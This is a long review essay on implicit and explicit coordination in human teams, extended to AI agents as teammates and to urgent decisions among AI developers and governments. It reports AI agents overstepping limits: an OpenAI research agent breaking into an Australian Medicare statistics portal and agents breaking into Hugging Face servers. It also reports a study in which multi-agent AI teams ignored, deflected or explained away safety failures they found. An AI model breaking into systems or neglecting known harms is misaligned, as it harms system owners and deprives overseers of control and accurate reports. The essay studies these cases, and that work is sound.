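Urban, Bowers and colleagues (1995) provide the second confirmation in *Workload, Team Structure, And Communication In Team Performance*, a study of 24 five-person teams. Their earlier technical report, *Effects of Workload on Communication Processes in Decision Making Teams* (1993), gives more detail. Undergraduates had to shoot down simulated targets approaching a home base. Each target required certain amounts of two resources, which team members could transfer to one another. In half the teams, everyone had the same information and abilities. In the other half,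 four members each covered a quarter of the radar display, while the fifth could see everything but could only hand out resources.

Under high workload, the number of targets stayed the same but they required more resources, on average seven units of each kind instead of five. The researchers transcribed five minutes of talk from each team and divided the teams in each condition into better and poorer performers, which left six of each under high workload. The better teams asked fewer questions than the poorer teams when the workload was high, but about the same number when it was low.

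This only partly fits a shift towards implicit coordination, because the better teams do not seem to have volunteered more information. Urban and colleagues report no difference in "statements" between better and poorer teams, and an unprompted report about a target or the speaker's own situation would normally have counted as one. They suggest that members of the better teams anticipated each other's needs. The better teams may also have had a clearer routine. Their questions often opened a regular sequence in which one member asked whose target was next, and its owner claimed it and listed the resources needed. Such a routine is explicit coordination, but it leaves a team with less to ask about.

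Teams that performed worse might also have asked more questions because they were already falling behind. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. Students in the high-workload condition also did not report a higher overall workload, although their teams hit fewer targets and took longer to hit them. A follow-up, *Effects Of Workload And Structure On Team Processes And Performance*, also varied time pressure and found that time pressure harmed performance more than the demand for extra resources did. Asking fewer questions might therefore affect a team differently when it is short of time.

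### Crews that did better by talking

Grote and colleagues' 2010 study of professional pilots points in the opposite direction. During their annual simulator training, 42 Airbus A320 crews had to land without flaps or slats, the parts of the wing that pilots extend to fly slowly enough for a normal landing. Experts rated the performance of crews lower when they coordinated more implicitly. Grote and colleagues concluded that explicit coordination was generally important for good performance.

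They could not trace the harm to a particular moment, because no single form of coordination was related to performance when they examined each phase of the approach separately. The seven best crews had more succinct and better-balanced exchanges than the six worst, so the crews that did well were not simply those that talked most.

In an earlier paper, Grote and colleagues found that cockpit crews performed better when they coordinated more explicitly. That paper also covers 42 crews flying the same kind of approach, so the two papers probably use the same recordings. If so, two of the three unfavourable results in Zimmermann's count come from one group of pilots.

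Grote and colleagues doubt that implicit coordination suits complex, busy situations. Standard procedures and common assumptions may not fit these situations, and a crew that relies on them may realise too late that it has to make a decision or depart from its routine. For example, two pilots can anticipate each other perfectly while continuing an approach they should have abandoned.

The third unfavourable result comes from Xiao's study of trauma and anaesthesia teams. These teams mostly coordinated without speaking, but their coordination broke down when members did not state problems clearly. Suppose a doctor is struggling to get a breathing tube into a patient's airway and keeps trying in silence. The nurse, anticipating the next step, gets ready to connect the ventilator. The nurse has correctly predicted what a doctor needs after placing the tube, but does not know that this doctor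 has yet to place it and now needs different equipment, because the doctor has not said so.

In a separate experiment by St Pierre and colleagues, 19 pairs, each a resident doctor and a nurse, had to anaesthetise an infant urgently in a simulation and ran into unexpected airway problems. They coordinated more explicitly than implicitly. A briefing beforehand did not change this balance, although briefings are supposed to build the shared understanding that lets people say less.

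How a team divides its work may also affect whether talk helps. Urban and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which teams that communicated more performed better if all members had the same information and abilities, but worse if members were specialists. Social Science Space (2011) summarises an experiment that found the reverse. In 24 three-person teams using C3Fire, a command-and-control simulation, more frequent communication predicted better performance when each member had a separate function and worse performance when members had several functions.

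The two experiments may differ in how much the members still had to work out among themselves. For the specialists in Urban and colleagues' experiment, the task fixed which way resources flowed, so a lot of talk could have been a sign of confusion. Specialists without a fixed arrangement have to tell each other what they need. In the C3Fire experiment, how well members monitored and coordinated predicted performance better than how often they communicated, however the team divided its work.

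### The amount of talk and its quality

A broader comparison gives much the same impression. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, combined 150 studies covering 9,702 teams. They separated the frequency of communication from its quality, meaning how clearly and effectively members got relevant information to each other. These are the average correlations with performance, after a correction for imprecise measurement:

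| What the researchers measured | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Information elaboration (members share information and use it fully) | 0.52 |
| Knowledge sharing (members share their expertise) | 0.44 |
| All measures of quality | 0.36 |
| All measures of frequency | 0.19 |
| Frequency as members reported it | 0.16 |
| Frequency as researchers counted it | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.15 means that the number of messages accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in performance. Information elaboration accounts for about 27 per cent. A halving of a team's messages is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence of how well the team is doing.

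The correlation for frequency also varies widely around its average. Marlow and colleagues estimate that in the middle 80 per cent of settings, the true correlation lies between −0.13 and 0.51, so in some kinds of team more talk goes with worse performance. For quality, the range is 0.19 to 0.54, which is entirely positive. They suspected that talk might help up to a point and then become a burden, but too few studies reported the figures needed to test this.

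The link between communication and performance was stronger in teams that had worked together longer. Marlow and colleagues suggest that familiar teams communicate more efficiently, because members know who has which expertise and exchange more of what the others don't already know. Each message could then matter more, even if familiar teams sent fewer of them. But the teams in this comparison had worked together for less than a year on average, and many were new, so we can't infer much from it about crews with a long history.

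Many of the studies asked team members to rate their own communication, and a successful team might remember its discussions as clearer than they were. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the overall correlation was nearly as high when outside observers assessed the communication (0.29, compared with 0.32 for members' own reports). The meta-analysis shows that the content of messages usually matters more than their number, but it did not compare high and low workloads, so it doesn't show how far a busy team can safely reduce its communication.

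### When a question is worth the time

Whether to ask depends on how likely an assumption is to be wrong and how much the mistake would cost. Let *c* be the time a question takes, *q* the chance that the assumption is wrong, and *L* the time the team would lose by acting on it. If the answer would reveal the mistake, asking saves time on average when

*q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose asking a question takes 6 seconds and acting on a wrong assumption delays the team by 120 seconds. Asking saves time on average if the assumption has more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. On a routine job, a practised team might be wrong once in a hundred times, so staying silent causes an average delay of 1.2 seconds, less than the 6 seconds needed to ask. After something unexpected happens, the same team might be wrong one time in five. The average delay from staying silent then rises to 24 seconds, so asking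 is faster.

The figures are invented, and some mistakes kill people as well as waste time. People also have to estimate *q* themselves, which is the harder problem. Their confidence comes from the same mental model that may no longer fit the situation, so they can feel most certain when they most need to ask. A team therefore needs conditions for speaking up that apply even when everyone feels certain.

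One such condition is a new kind of event. According to the theory in *Building team effectiveness through adaptation*, a team has to change its balance of implicit and explicit coordination when its mental model no longer fits the task. Whether a change has this effect depends partly on who is in the team and how the team is organised. For a combat information centre, an extra aircraft on the screen might only mean more of the same work, while a failed radar could leave members unsure who can still see what.

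The theory also distinguishes action phases, when a team carries out its work, from transition phases, when it prepares for what comes next. It predicts that teams do better with mainly implicit coordination during action and mainly explicit coordination during transitions. This could reconcile some of the conflicting results. A helicopter team that has planned its mission can say less while flying it, but pilots who find that their flaps won't extend are in both phases at once, because they have to plan while flying. The less time they have, the more tempted they are to skip the planning.

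The theory has only indirect support so far. In a study of service companies and their clients, which Zimmermann also reviews, implicit coordination was associated with better project performance, but in projects made up of many separable parts, this association weakened as complexity increased. The result fits the idea that teams have more to discuss when their work is complicated, but those projects were very different from emergencies.

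Team members also need to speak when a decision is made. Xiao found that trauma teams communicated explicitly mainly when they reached a decisive point and had to reassess the patient. The anti-air warfare coordinator can anticipate that the tactical action officer will need an aircraft's speed before deciding whether to warn it, but can't anticipate the decision in the same way, because the officer may have good reasons for either choice. If the officer decides silently, one subordinate may prepare for a warning while another prepares to fire.

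Actions that people must time closely together, such as lifting a patient who may have a neck injury, also usually need an explicit signal. Zimmermann points out that the signal need not be a word. A doctor who looks at a colleague and points to the defibrillator gives an instruction as clear as a spoken one.

People can sometimes coordinate tight timing without a deliberate signal. Zheng and colleagues asked students with no experience of keyhole surgery to grasp and cut a thread with surgical instruments. Eight pairs of strangers made more anticipatory movements than eight students working alone with both hands, and these movements shortened the task. Presumably each partner could see the other's instrument moving. People lifting a patient, however, may be watching the patient's head and neck instead of each other, so they need someone to count.

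### Order and disorder in nine student teams

A team that returns to explicit talk also has to know when to stop. *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training* (David, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) examined how medical teams moved between orderly and disorderly coordination during an eight-week course in advanced life support. Only nine teams took part, each made up of four master's students treating a simulated patient in cardiac arrest. One student led, one gave the drugs and two performed resuscitation. The study compared each team's first practice round with its final assessment.

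They sorted what people said into 14 kinds of behaviour, such as instructions, acknowledgements and information given without a request, and noted whether the leader or another member was speaking. This gave 28 codes. They then took a short run of consecutive codes, about 20 to 25 at a time, and calculated its entropy:

*H* = −∑ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the run that has code *i*. By moving the window along one code at a time, they could follow how the entropy changed.

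Entropy (*H*) is low when a few behaviours dominate and high when a team's talk is spread over many. If a run of 20 behaviours consists of 10 instructions from the leader and 10 acknowledgements from the others, *H* is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it contains 10 kinds of behaviour, twice each, *H* is 2.30. David and colleagues treated peaks in entropy as points where a team was changing its pattern of coordination. They classed a stretch between peaks as orderly if it was long and had low entropy, and as disorderly if it was short.

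Instructors gave higher ratings to teams with more frequent peaks, both before and after training. In the final assessment, peaks made up between 4.3 and 6.0 per cent of each team's sequence, and each extra percentage point was associated with a rating about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale. David and colleagues also report that better teams spent more time in orderly coordination after training, but their statistics for this result are inconsistent.

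Trainers can learn more from what the teams said during disorder. The four better teams continued to give instructions and acknowledge messages, and they spoke up and monitored each other more. In the five weaker teams, acknowledgements fell from 17 per cent of behaviour in orderly periods to 3 per cent in disorderly ones, and instructions fell below 5 per cent. Monitoring and helping each other both count as implicit coordination, and the better teams did more of both than the weaker teams during orderly periods. The better teams seem to have coordinated implicitly in orderly periods and kept up their explicit communication during disorder.

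With nine teams, one unusual group could have produced much of this pattern. The weaker teams may also have stopped giving instructions because nobody knew what to do, in which case more instructions would not have helped. Entropy is also a rough measure of order, because it depends on how often each behaviour occurs within a run but not on the sequence. Ten instructions followed by ten acknowledgements get the same score as ten instructions that are each acknowledged promptly, though only the second pattern looks like a team that is working well.

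### Shared knowledge or interaction

David and colleagues could study coordination without measuring what anyone knew. Some researchers think this is the right way to study a team's thinking. Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman argue that team cognition lies in the interaction between members, and that what individual members know cannot explain it, however similar their knowledge is. *Team coordination dynamics* takes this approach, treating coordination as something that changes from moment to moment, and criticises the shared mental model approach for treating it as static.

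*Common ground and coordination in joint activity* supports a similar view by comparing teamwork with conversation. Speakers rarely follow a script or an outside leader, and the conversation's direction depends on which topics come up and how the others react. Even someone with a complete list of what two people knew beforehand could not predict how their conversation would go.

The experiment on uninhabited aircraft, in which mixed teams adapted better than teams that had stayed together, also fits this view. If knowing one's teammates mattered most, the teams that had stayed together should have had the advantage. Stout and colleagues' results also support Cooke and Gorman, since similar mental models did not lead to more efficient communication in their study either.

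A defender of shared mental models could reply that members of the mixed teams already had most of the relevant knowledge, because everyone had learned the task in an earlier session. The new teammates had not worked together, but they could still have compatible knowledge of the aircraft, the mission and each other's roles. The experiment is therefore a better test of familiarity than of shared knowledge.

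Other studies suggest that knowledge matters too. Fisher and colleagues studied 32 student teams running simulated businesses. Teams with more similar mental models reported more implicit coordination, which helped explain their better performance. Marques-Quinteiro and colleagues studied 42 tactical teams in a Portuguese police unit and found that implicit coordination was linked to better performance through adaptive behaviour, such as staying calm and finding new solutions. The link was stronger in teams with well-developed mental models. But both studies report correlations, so Cooke and Gorman could answer that good interaction gives people similar models.

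Zimmermann cites research in which 44 per cent of aviation accidents happened on a crew's first flight together and 73 per cent on its first day. These figures also suggest that familiarity helps, which seems to contradict the finding that new teams adapt better. However, airlines often change their crews, and without knowing what share of all flights new crews make, it is impossible to say how much more dangerous those flights are.

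The two views are more compatible than this dispute suggests. The coordinator needs knowledge to see why a change in an aircraft's speed matters, and needs to hear from the officer that the plan has changed. But the views lead to different checks. Someone who trusts stored knowledge would test each member before the mission, while someone who follows Cooke and Gorman would watch how the team responds when something goes wrong. During an emergency, only the second check is practical, because team members can observe an interaction but not one another's mental models.

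### Signs that a team should start asking again

None of these studies tested a set of warning signs, but their findings suggest several. One is that team members stop acknowledging messages. A leader who gives an instruction and hears nothing can't be sure that someone is carrying it out. The usual remedy is closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats or acknowledges the message and the sender confirms that the receiver has understood it. This requires extra messages, so a team might reserve it for instructions that would be dangerous to miss.

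Another sign is help that no longer fits. Two people may do the same job, one may undo what another has done, or someone may bring equipment that nobody can use. David and colleagues list duplicated actions, conflicting actions and forgotten tasks among the results of poor coordination. Watching more closely may not show what has gone wrong. Bill has to ask whether Tom is advancing or retreating, because the hose moves in both cases.

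A team should also speak when a step doesn't produce the expected result. If a shock doesn't restore the patient's heart rhythm but the next step is already in the protocol, a short announcement is enough. When there is no obvious next step in the protocol, everyone has to guess what the others will do. The leader can end the guessing by stating what they think is wrong and what they intend to do, then asking whether anyone has seen anything that doesn't fit.

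In Urban and colleagues' experiment, the poorer teams asked more questions than the better ones when the workload was high, and more questions would only have filled the communication channel. When several people suddenly ask about the same thing, they have probably lost their shared understanding of the situation. One update from the leader may answer them all, provided that the leader's own information is right.

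Silence is most worrying after a change that someone should have mentioned. If an aircraft has turned and the person tracking it has said nothing for a minute, a teammate has reason to ask, even if the turn proves unimportant.

The wording of the question also matters. People who have different things in mind can easily all answer yes to "Are we all agreed?" Asking "What do you think track 1234 is doing?" makes each person describe how they understand the situation, which can reveal differences. When a decision depends on a fact someone has reported, it is better still to ask a question that makes them check the source again. On the Vincennes, asking what altitude the console was showing at that moment would have made the officer check the report that the aircraft was descending.

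## Whether AI assistants volunteer what people need

Some of the teammates who have to anticipate people's needs are now AI agents. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so when people there must decide quickly, an agent may be the first to learn what they need to know. Suppose an agent runs safety tests overnight and can't open one of the files. The manager who reads the results in the morning has no reason to ask about that file. Like the tactical action officer who hasn't seen track 1234 turn, the manager will find out only if someone volunteers the information.

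Most of the experiments on people working with machine teammates used software much simpler than today's language models, or a person pretending to be software. The newest findings are about language models working only with each other.

### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, compared 30 three-member crews that flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets, communicating by typed messages. The navigator told the pilot where to go next and the speed and altitude limits there. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera, and the photographer told the others when the picture was good.

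In ten crews the pilot was a student new to the task. In another ten it was an experimenter who followed a script for giving and requesting information at the right moments. In the last ten it was a computer program built on ACT-R, a model of human memory and thinking. The program had a vocabulary of 58,000 words but had trouble with loosely worded messages.

These are the averages per mission:

| | Program as pilot | Student as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
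|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Inquiries, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Team performance score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |

Status updates are the closest of these measures to volunteered information, although some may have been answers to inquiries. Crews with the program sent the fewest updates. In the all-human crews, inquiries fell between the first mission and the last, as expected if members were learning to anticipate each other. In crews with the program, inquiries started low and stayed low.

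Cooke and colleagues concluded that the crews with the program requested more information than they volunteered, but their averages suggest otherwise, since these crews sent more than twice as many updates as inquiries. The ratio of updates to inquiries, using the average of the first and last missions' inquiries, was about 2.6 for these crews, 1.8 for those with a student pilot and 1.7 for those with the experimenter. Judging the crews by this ratio would rank the ones that told each other least as the best at anticipating. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) report that the all-human crews both volunteered and requested more, which fits the figures better.

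Crews that volunteered more information tended to perform better and to cope better with surprises, such as a new target. According to Demir and colleagues, volunteering information helped performance less in crews with the program. Crews with the experimenter did best on both performance measures. Crews with the program scored about as well overall as crews with a student pilot (the difference was not significant), but handled each target less efficiently.

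It is hard to say how much of this came from volunteering. The experimenter was a better pilot than the students, and the students were better than the program, which also stopped interacting with its crew altogether in four missions.

The counts may also understate how much the crews with the program told each other. Because the program was easily confused, the researchers told its teammates to put everything about a target into a single message. The navigator's sample message gave the target's name and type, the speed and altitude limits, and the radius within which the drone had to fly. An ordinary crew might have sent those facts in several messages, each of which could count as an update.

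### What people tell a machine

People may also communicate differently simply because they think a teammate is a machine. In an earlier experiment that Demir and colleagues describe, all 20 crews had a human pilot, but half the crews were led to believe that the pilot was a program. The navigators and photographers in those crews made more suggestions but planned less. They also liked the pilot more and felt less busy, but their crews handled targets less efficiently. A better program might not remove this effect, because the pilots in both groups were participants who could understand ordinary English.

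In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied what information people volunteer when equipment fails. Each of their 30 crews had two participants and an experimenter who pretended to be an AI pilot. After one routine mission, the crews flew four with failures, such as a display that stopped showing the altitude or a pilot that responded wrongly to messages.

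The participants volunteered more information to each other in the missions with failures, and the navigator also volunteered more to the pilot. The photographer did too, but that increase narrowly missed significance. The theory of implicit coordination predicts this pattern for a team under strain. But the missions with failures always came after the routine one, so the participants may simply have learned what their teammates needed.

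Volunteering more information was associated with more trust between the two participants, but not with more trust in the supposed AI pilot. The experiment had the pilot answer questions but never volunteer anything, so it can't show whether people would trust an AI teammate more if it did.

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compares what are almost certainly the same crews by the training they had received. In some crews, the pilot sent and requested information earlier than usual during a single training mission. Those crews later had higher anticipation ratios, took their photographs faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. Crews whose training emphasised the pilot's limitations had trust in the pilot that held up better over time, but they performed no better than crews with ordinary training.

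The participants seem to have learned from the early messages when to share information, although nobody told them to copy the pilot. If this carries over to real AI systems, an assistant that volunteers the right information might also get better information from the people it works with, and one that waits for questions might lead them to wait as well.

### The price of an unwanted message

An AI agent can write a report with almost no effort, but a person still has to read it. Suppose 20 agents work for one person, each sends an unrequested report every five minutes, and each report takes 15 seconds to read. Four reports arrive every minute, so reading them takes all of the person's time. If one in ten matters, the person learns something useful every two and a half minutes but has no time to act on it. By the message count worked out earlier, volunteering information reduces the number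 of messages only if people want more than half of what they receive, and here the person wants only a tenth.

Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, tested whether unrequested prompts are worth the attention they take. Two teams of 14 US soldiers each took part in ten simulated combat missions with crewed and robotic vehicles. In half of the missions, a decision-support system (not a language model) alerted the soldiers when it might help to switch tasks or call a standard manoeuvre. The researchers subtracted each soldier's standardised workload from the team's standardised performance, based on mission time.

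This score was about half a standard deviation higher in missions with the system, so the prompts probably didn't distract more than they helped. But the system also gave the soldiers a tool for reassigning tasks, and the prompts might have achieved little without it. The score also doesn't show which prompts were useful.

The team whose members knew each other less well gained more. Its average score rose from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other team's rose from −0.27 to −0.07. Perhaps prompts partly make up for teammates not knowing each other well, though the two teams could differ in many other ways.

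Commanders seemed to benefit much less than drivers and gunners. There were only four commanders, and a further analysis found no clear difference between roles, so this may be due to chance. If the difference is real, an assistant that sends extra messages during a hurried decision may help the person in charge least.

An assistant can avoid interrupting people by saying little, but then it may leave out something they need. The user could ask once to be told about anything that blocks the work, and would then hear about a missing file without having to suspect it was missing. But the user has to foresee what kind of thing will matter. An agent could follow that request perfectly and still not mention that the tests ran on the wrong version of the software, because they ran without trouble and nothing was blocked.

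### AI teams in which nobody checks

When several AI agents share a job, one may also leave a problem for another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents, all running on Anthropic's models. No people took part in the work.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even a program that treated nobody else would have cost

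(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how much safety to give up.

In the team version, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always do worse in teams, though. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, on the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

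Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to read the transcripts of each run. In the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents left the problem to others, explained it away or ignored it. The paper calls this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

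Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference shrank to about 4 points after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence that the lack of checking mattered, but the size of the effect is less certain. The model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's outcome beforehand, which might have made it more likely to find neglect in the runs that went badly, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model.

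In the basic version of the team, the agents who wrote the parts of the program didn't volunteer what they noticed, but they also had no way to message each other. Giving them a group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

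Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it, including parts other agents had written. In the sepsis task, this raised the teams' safety scores by about 26 points on average, although the results were uneven for two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, and raised scores by about 32 points. The specification alone raised them by about 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test more.

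A similar arrangement also helped with writing consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With one older model, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

The safety lead seems to have an advantage because it has both the duty to look at the whole and the authority to act on what it finds. An agent that wrote one part of a program may have no reason to think a fault elsewhere is its responsibility, and agents that take too much initiative can also cause harm. A human team can have the same problem if everyone is ordered to volunteer information but nobody has to check what is still missing.

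In a group of agents working for a person, the lead could also collect the others' reports and decide which ones justify an interruption. That would protect the person from four messages a minute, but the person would rely much more on one agent's judgement of what they need. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a lead made the agents' work safer, but they did not test whether it told a human the right things in time.

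## Urgent decisions among AI developers and officials

Even if an AI agent tells a manager in time that something has gone wrong, the manager may still have to tell a chief executive, a security agency and perhaps a foreign government, whose staff have never met the manager and don't know what the agent was testing. People who expect very rapid progress in AI worry that these conversations will have to happen within hours. Implicit coordination would then look attractive because it lets people act together with less discussion.

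William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could speed up research enough to bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and important, hard-to-reverse decisions would then come in quick succession. If a century of progress took five years, events would move twenty times as fast, and officials who would once have had three weeks to discuss a problem would have about a day.

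In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies have therefore had to speed up their own move to newer encryption standards, which they had planned for several years from now and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

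A shorter deadline leaves people less time to talk, and other obstacles can also keep them from communicating. The channel may be full, as when two firefighters radio at once and neither message gets through. A message may arrive when nobody has the attention to read it or see why it matters. Secrecy rules may bar the person who needs the information from receiving it. The sender may also need approval from a lawyer or manager first. Research on implicit coordination mostly concerns the channel and people's attention. A company and a government can email or telephone each other at any hour, so the channel is rarely the problem between them.

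### Where the time went in the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what people did next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a compilation of press reports, adds some later dates from the Guardian. Together they give this sequence, in Australian time:

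| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 1.5 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the national signals intelligence agency | About 4 |
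| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 7 |

The two sides took 95 days to begin discussing the breach, and almost none of that delay came from a lack of time to talk. For up to 54 days, OpenAI's security team apparently didn't know about the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. That is a problem of attention, and software that flagged break-ins as they happened might have prevented most of the delay.

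OpenAI chose to wait for the next 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but it now says that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A coordinator in a combat information centre would make the same mistake by waiting to identify an aircraft before reporting that it had turned towards the ship.

When OpenAI did send the message, it volunteered the information to the wrong people and in a misleading form. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. It was about a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's security staff checked whether the vulnerability was real, as people normally do with such a tip. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

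According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their "technical counterparties". Kwon said that it would have been better to tell government officials directly. By Hoeft's definition, the email was only an attempt at implicit coordination, because its recipients did not at first understand what they had received. Similarly, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes a minister as saying that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on 22 September.

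The government and OpenAI had better opportunities to talk. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time. Later, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They could have asked the company about its plans instead of trying to predict them.

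The breach was not an emergency. The agent obtained some non-public data, but the government said no personal information was involved, and Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". People might have moved much faster if they had feared for patients' records. Still, if progress became twenty times as fast, 95 days would bring as much change as five years did before. Starting the conversations earlier would help much more than shortening them.

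### What an AI summary could speed up

The same dates show where AI summaries would save time. An assistant that read the agency's inbox continuously and sent urgent messages to the right person would have saved about a day and a half of the 95 days, and perhaps several more days if it had explained why this tip was unusual. An assistant that read the agent's activity as it happened could have saved up to 54 days.

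Secrecy is harder to ease. A model could prepare a version of a report without the sensitive details, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining details are safe to share together. Legal clearance also needs a person, because a model can't take responsibility for sending a message. It can draft the message and mark the sentences that a lawyer needs to see, which might cut a three-hour review to one hour. If a message takes one hour to write and nine to clear, writing it instantly shortens the process by only a tenth.

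The lawyers' caution is understandable. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A company in that position has reason to examine every sentence it sends to a government, including those that would help officials respond. However, no document made public so far shows that legal review caused the 29-day delay.

Summaries can also introduce errors. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records. A summary might shorten this to "the model did not access patient records", which is a stronger claim. An official who read only the summary would not know there was anything left to check. Human reports can contain errors too. An Associated Press article published by ABC News dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the other accounts. Somebody deciding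 which server logs to preserve would need to check the original record.

### Warnings that leave out the reason

The US government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI say that they reported them "promptly" and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how prompt they were.

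The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December 2026. Three US government bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption.

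Both messages can be true. A weakness that only a few governments could exploit may not endanger someone's bank account but may seriously endanger a network that carries military secrets. But the agencies didn't name the affected algorithms or explain the difference, and *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government.

People were also unsure which discovery the NSA meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer encryption standards. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the NSA's warning concerned different algorithms, ones already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner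 through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA.

A short message is enough only for listeners who can fill in the rest. The US and British agencies had a secure channel and an established relationship, so one could brief the other. Most people who run computer systems had neither, and had to act on the instruction to adopt the new standards without knowing the reason for it. The instruction was clear enough to follow, but they couldn't judge how urgent it was for them. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first half of 2027 for their own. The difference may reflect how hard each organisation's systems are to change, or what each knows about the threat.

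OpenAI told the US government promptly about the cryptographic discoveries but took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The cases differ in too many ways to show clearly why. Researchers were deliberately testing the models' cryptographic abilities, so they would have recognised what they had found. The Medicare breach was embarrassing and possibly criminal. OpenAI may also have known whom to call in Washington but not in Canberra. It has also changed its practice since the breach. Kwon said in October that it now reports such incidents immediately, but without the dates of the cryptographic discoveries we can't tell whether they came before or after that change.

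### When staff don't know what they may share

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the three had done.

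The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to their letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

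The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to restrict some information, since a full description of how an agent broke into a server could help attackers. The researchers may also have shared only what METR needed.

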